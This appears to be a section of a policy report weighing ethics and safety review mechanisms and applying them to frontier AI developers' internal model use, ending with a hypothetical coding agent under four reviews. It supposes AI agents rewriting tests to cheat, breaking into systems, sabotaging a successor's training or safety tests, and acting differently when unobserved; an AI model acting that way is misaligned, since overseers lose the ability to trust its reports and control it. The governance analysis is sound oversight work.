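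### Timing and the power to stop work

Early review and binding power usually go together, but some reviews had only one of them. Conditional acceptance by a conference is binding but late. Nearly all the authors who faced it in 2021 complied, although several of the conditions required only clarification. The STIR social scientists arrived early enough to affect experiments but had no power over them, and two-thirds of the studies recorded practical adjustments. The Zurich persuasion researchers also received early, non-binding advice, and they ignored it. P3CO was both early and binding, and it led NIH to drop one project and the riskiest part of another. Timing therefore seems to limit how deep a change can go, while binding power matters most when researchers don't want to make the change.

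One argument for early review is that a team that has already collected its data would have to pay to redo that work. But no study has compared the results of reviewing similar projects at different stages, so the support for early review comes from sound reasoning and uneven cases.

An early plan also can't show what a team will find or how its methods will change, as they reportedly did in Zurich. This is a good reason to add a second review when a plan changes. The US biology policy of July 2026 has a version of this, requiring scientists to stop if their research unexpectedly becomes dangerous, but it is too new to judge.

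The evidence that binding power goes with real changes is stronger, because officials stopped particular projects on known dates. It is much less certain that stopping them made anyone safer. Binding rules can also drive away people whose work posed little danger, as the withdrawal of the botulinum researchers suggests.

A panel with limited power, like Stanford's, may avoid some of that harm. Stanford HAI argues that making the process a condition of the grant brings in everyone, whereas a voluntary service would mainly attract researchers who already cared about ethics. That is an advantage, but a reluctant researcher can still get through by promising very little.

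### What triggers a review

Reviewers can't change work that never reaches them. The contrast between P3CO's four referrals and NIH's mass suspensions in 2025 is fairly strong evidence that the number of reviews depends on who flags the work and what they have to prove. The two NeurIPS committees' flags didn't match, which also supports this conclusion.

A list of dangerous materials makes it easier to decide which work needs review, but it leaves gaps. At the Reno workshop on biology's 2024 policy, one participant worried that work outside a list would become "automatically okay", Gillum and colleagues report. Broad wording can cover too much. Another participant said that university scientists routinely change which species a pathogen infects, and that applying the clause about such changes to every *E. coli* experiment on campus would be "a lot of work".

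Stanford reviews every proposal that its funder wants to support, whether or not anyone has flagged it, and its panellists often found risks that the researchers had missed. Large conferences receive too many submissions to do this, with nearly 20,000 sent to ICLR alone for 2026. They could instead screen every paper briefly and fully review a random sample of those that nobody flagged, which would also show how much the screeners miss. Biology's new review body has the power to run a similar audit.

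### Who reviews the work

It is unclear whether independent reviewers achieve more than insiders. Axon's outside board obtained a public commitment on face recognition but could not stop the company's plans for armed drones. OpenAI's own staff found the faults that led the company to shelve a model. Insiders can read training logs that outsiders never see, but they work for people who may want the project to go ahead.

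One compromise is internal audit, in which auditors work for a company but check its controls separately from the managers who run them. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, a 2025 paper, notes that such units are standard in listed companies and financial firms, while checks on frontier AI remain largely confined to narrow technical areas. Internal auditors could inspect a company's computer systems to see whether staff had carried out a promise made in a safety meeting. They would still depend on the company for their jobs, so they can supplement outside review but not replace it.

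Greene and colleagues found that expert biology reviewers don't always agree. Pairs of experts agreed more often on whether to modify or stop a project (81%) than on milder measures (53%), but mainly because few wanted to do either.

A larger panel is more likely to include a dissenter. For the two projects that some experts wanted to stop, doubling a panel of five would cut the chance of having no dissenter from 24% to 6% for one and from 51% to 26% for the other. Greene and colleagues also suggest that panellists form their views privately and state them in full before any discussion, which would require almost no extra resources and is meant to stop confident or senior members from dominating.

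Reviewers also need enough knowledge of the subject for researchers to take them seriously. One researcher told Nishi and colleagues that computer science reviewers had focused on one aspect of the work and missed "a larger picture". But reviewers from the same subfield may share its blind spots. Some NeurIPS ethics reviewers excused questionable datasets because the whole subfield used them. Stanford's mix of reviewers from inside and outside a field is a sensible response, although nobody has compared it with other combinations.

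### Specific questions

*Farsight* provides the only randomised evidence on any of these features. People could list more harms after using its tailored examples, but not after using a general written guide. This supports using specific prompts to aid reflection.

Prunkl and colleagues describe British nanoscientists who were given a very open prompt. Most wrote about minor risks such as laboratory safety. In interviews, they said they lacked guidance and felt "out of their depth". Those who looked at larger effects had brought in specialists from other disciplines. Stanford's template is more specific, with questions about whose interests a project represents, whom it excludes, and what could go wrong if the tool malfunctions in use.

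Specific questions don't always change people's minds. In Greene and colleagues' study, the students' ratings stayed steady. Prunkl and colleagues also warn that overly prescriptive guidance could produce boilerplate.

A second round of questions can make stock answers less useful. In an example from Stanford HAI, a team building a tool to help doctors make decisions says it will follow the principle of "augmenting, not replacing" their judgment. The panel might then ask how the design does this, and what happens when a busy doctor accepts every suggestion. The team can answer the first question with a slogan, but it has to describe a feature of the tool to answer the second.

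### Follow-up, publication and cost

Researchers have little reason to keep a promise that nobody will check. After a rejection from ICLR, authors often dropped the concessions they had made to reviewers. Conditional acceptance worked better, but it covered only a few papers, and no one has published a check on Stanford's commitments. The case for follow-up is plausible but mostly untested. Strict enforcement could encourage researchers to promise less, though a reviewer could reduce that risk by letting a team replace a safeguard with a better one if the team explains why.

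Publishing a review's decisions lets outsiders find out whether the review works, though no study shows that it makes researchers more careful. ICLR's public records let researchers trace what happened to flagged papers. A similar study of US biology reviews isn't possible because those reviews are secret.

Openness can discourage honesty, though. Prunkl and colleagues point out that researchers and their employers may fear legal or political trouble if they admit a risk. Some details could also help an attacker. For reports on AI models that companies use internally, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) suggests a confidential annex for regulators on how the company guards against malicious employees, and a public summary of the risk that the model itself misbehaves.

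Longer reviews don't reliably lead to more change. Deng and colleagues' template probably didn't take the interns much longer than many NeurIPS authors spent on their statements. But it came earlier in the research and seems to have affected plans more, though the studies measured different things. For most projects, a short review at the planning stage is probably the best use of time, with longer reviews reserved for serious dangers.

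### Proposals for conferences and funders

Prunkl and colleagues propose measures that would mainly improve the statements. They suggest that conferences explain why they require statements, provide examples and training, and give authors access to ethics experts. Conferences could also reward effort by awarding prizes, encouraging authors to cite good statements, and letting reviewers consider a statement's quality. These measures could help with reflection and disclosure, but a prize is unlikely to persuade a team to collect its data again. All of the measures would also take effect after the research unless authors began preparing much earlier.

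Nishi and colleagues propose a process aimed more directly at the research. Authors who resubmit a paper would confidentially disclose any earlier ethics flag and say whether they had changed the research or disputed the concern. An independent ethics reviewer would then assess the concern, and the new reviewers would not see the earlier review or scores. This process would make it harder to escape criticism by moving to another conference. It would also protect authors from the many mistaken flags, since the new conference would not have to accept the earlier verdict. However, it would depend on authors' honesty, because most conferences keep rejected papers private by default.

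They also propose an early ethics submission that authors would have to complete before submitting a full paper. Reviewers could then question the data collection and experiments while researchers could still change them. The workload would be heavy because conferences would also have to read plans that never became papers. Some researchers would also worry about revealing ideas to rivals. Conferences could start with projects that collect personal data or build tools for attacking computers.

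Stanford HAI wants the US National Science Foundation, which already asks grant applicants how their work could benefit society, to ask about harm as well. One or two extra reviewers could join the existing panels. This would reach many projects before they started, but unlike Stanford's own system, it doesn't have the funder judge scientific merit first. If the same panel scores merit and harm together, an applicant who admits a serious risk may lose the grant to one who hides it.

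### The case against mandatory review

Delay is the best-documented drawback, as biology's funding pause of 2014 and suspensions of 2025 showed. In AI, even a short review could take up much of a product's development time. Biology's new review body has 90 days to make a recommendation, where practicable. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* uses a 2024 estimate of roughly 110 days between major model releases. Safeguards also cost money. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* argues that OpenAI's extra computing costs for monitoring will make it harder for new companies to build frontier models.

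Supporters of review can answer that some delays prevent harm and that a deadline limits the others. This is convincing for a few very dangerous projects but much weaker for thousands of ordinary ones, where most of the delay would achieve nothing.

Vague standards make delay and evasion more likely. Participants at the Reno workshop asked for real case studies showing what had worried the government and how the policy would apply, and for someone they could call with questions. Examples can't settle every case, and participants recognised that strict definitions soon become outdated. But a body that publishes its reasoning builds up examples over time, which is another reason to publish decisions.

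Some of the same participants feared that research would move to places with weaker rules. This is plausible, since US biology policy has never fully covered privately funded research, but nobody has measured how much work has moved. In AI, the fear is mostly about China. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A 90-day review would use up a quarter to a half of that lead if American companies made no progress during the review.

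Work wouldn't all stop during a review, because researchers would keep working on other things. At the rate the AI Futures Project estimated for Anthropic's delay, a 90-day review would postpone dangerous capabilities by only about five or six days, though the rate may not hold for longer delays. The same calculation weakens the case for using reviews to slow AI down. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would probably require an agreement with China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

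The hardest objection to answer is that researchers may comply only on paper, as has happened with stock impact statements and biosafety paperwork. Gillum and colleagues cite research showing that senior scientists often resist safety requirements. Penalties alone won't solve this, because a researcher who fears punishment may just fill out the form more carefully. Reviewers would have to inspect something other than the form, such as the laboratory, the dataset or the model.

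These objections are much stronger against broad mandates than against narrow ones. Requiring every author to write a page about societal impact puts a small burden on many people and has changed little beyond wording. A binding review of the few projects that could cause a disaster is more likely to be worth the effort, provided it clearly defines which projects it covers and someone checks for any it misses.

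### What is different about advanced AI

Much of the work at frontier developers never goes to a conference or a grant panel. A company can pay for the research itself, keep the results secret and use a new model internally before anyone outside knows it exists. Delaney and colleagues report that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before release. Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before announcing it.

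Internal models can also be more dangerous than public ones. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that staff may use versions without the usual safeguards and give these models access to private code or the ability to start training runs. Customers and journalists can't report problems with a model they have never seen. Regulators need information to decide what to investigate, but without such reports they can get it only by investigating. By contrast, the US nuclear regulator has inspectors on site, and drug companies must submit their plans before they begin trials.

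California's and New York's laws cover internal use only loosely. They require developers to reconsider their safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines that word, according to Kwon and Casper. OpenAI's governance framework applies to models the company has released and "in some cases" to internal models that might get around human oversight.

A model's abilities may also appear only after training, or after someone gives it better tools. OpenAI needed further tests to confirm how good Astra was at hacking. A biologist who plans to make a virus spread more easily can describe the intended result, but an AI developer may know that a model will become more capable without knowing which dangerous skills it will gain. Internal models keep changing as staff retrain them and connect them to other systems, so a single approval soon goes out of date.

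General-purpose methods are also hard to review because people can use them in so many settings. Stanford HAI found it more useful to examine a technology in the setting where people will use it than on its own. A panel can ask how an insurer might misuse a tool for diagnosing cancer, but it can't ask about every possible use of a model that writes, plans and programs. Frontier developers therefore test for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, that would matter in many settings. Such testing is manageable, but it can miss harms that depend on the setting, such as bias in hiring.

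AI systems now do part of the research. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that AI models produce most of the code at major AI companies, and Kwon and Casper quote his remark that Claude was "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude". Much ethics review is meant to make researchers stop and think about a choice. If an agent makes hundreds of choices overnight, there may be no human decision to discuss. A misbehaving model could also corrupt the training data or safety tests for its successor, so reviewers can't always trust evidence that a company's own models helped produce.

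### Proposals for review before training or internal use

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes phasing in reviews that take place before training. Companies would first have to notify the government of large training runs. As the risks grew, they would have to submit a risk assessment or safety case covering expected abilities, security and plans for testing. Eventually the runs might need approval, as rocket launches and some biological experiments already do. The paper argues that there is time for a review because companies plan such expensive runs well in advance.

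OpenAI has proposed requiring safety documentation at a different point, when a company wants to continue a reinforcement learning run already under way. The documentation could then use evidence that didn't exist when training began. OpenAI's early guidelines cover technical safeguards, how staff operate the run, and investigations of model misbehavior.

Delaney and colleagues focus on companies' internal use of AI models. They would require a new safety case when an internal model is riskier than any the company has released, because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or was trained in a way that makes bad behaviour harder to rule out. The company would have to argue from the model's means (what it can do), motive (whether it tends to cause harm) and opportunity (what access and monitoring would allow). It would also have to present the best arguments against its own conclusion.

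If a change largely invalidated the earlier safety case, the company would have 14 days to replace it. It would also report every three months, in case many small changes had added up. These rules suit continually changing models much better than a single approval does. But 14 days is a long time for an agent with access to a company's computers. The proposal would also require only that internal use add no meaningful risk beyond that of publicly available AI, so companies could justify more dangerous internal models as public ones become more dangerous.

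*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies disclose a model's abilities, uses, safeguards and governance. Amodei's principles for legislation go beyond disclosure. Mowshowitz lists them in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) as risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators with access like an employee's, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Embedded evaluators could help most with the circular problem that Kwon and Casper describe, because they could notice a risky project before the company reported it.

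### A coding agent under four reviews

Suppose a company wants to build an agent that can finish a week of programming without help. It plans to train an existing model for three months with reinforcement learning on software tasks, rewarding solutions that pass automatic tests. The agent will run code throughout. Staff will use early versions to help build the company's next model, and customers will get the finished agent a few months later. The agent might learn to break into computers, since good programmers can find flaws in code. It might also learn to cheat by rewriting the tests, or damage the systems that train its successor.

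With a *conference statement*, reviewers would first hear of the project when the company submitted a paper, perhaps a year after training. They would see the method and the test scores, and might object that the paper doesn't cover hacking. The authors would probably add a paragraph and might decide not to release the training tasks, but customers would already be using the agent. If the company never submitted a paper, these reviewers would never review the project.

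A *funding-stage review* would apply only if the project needed a grant. If university partners applied for one to design the training tasks, the panel could ask what the agent would learn from tasks about security flaws and how anyone would notice cheating. The partners might agree to leave out the tasks that involve attacks and add a check for whether the agent rewrites its own tests. Both are changes of method that would be easy to make at this stage. But the panel would probably learn nothing about the company's internal use of the agent, and the company could pay for the omitted tasks itself.

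An *advisory company board* could see far more, including the results of earlier models, the systems the agent will be able to reach and the planned launch date. It might recommend training the agent without internet access and preventing it from changing the code that trains its successor. The company's leaders might accept the first recommendation but reject the second because it would slow their own research and a rival has just released a similar agent. OpenAI's leaders can likewise reject the advice of its Safety Advisory Group. The board would have changed how the agent was trained, but the agent could still alter its successor's training.

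A *binding review before training* would start with the company's safety case. Reviewers should give little weight to any argument that the existing model can't break into well-defended systems, because the training is meant to make it more capable. They would learn more from records of how often the model had cheated on tests and what it did when it seemed to be unobserved. They could allow the training on condition that the agent had no internet access, that staff tested it every two weeks, and that training stopped if it passed a specified hacking test. They could also ban the internal use that worried the advisory board, or refuse the whole project.

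These reviewers would still be judging an agent that did not yet exist, so much would depend on the tests during training. If the rule covered only large training runs, the company could also avoid it by improving the agent through many small updates. To prevent this, the regulator would have to base the trigger on what the agent can do and which systems it can reach. It would also need people inside the company who could tell when the agent had met that trigger.
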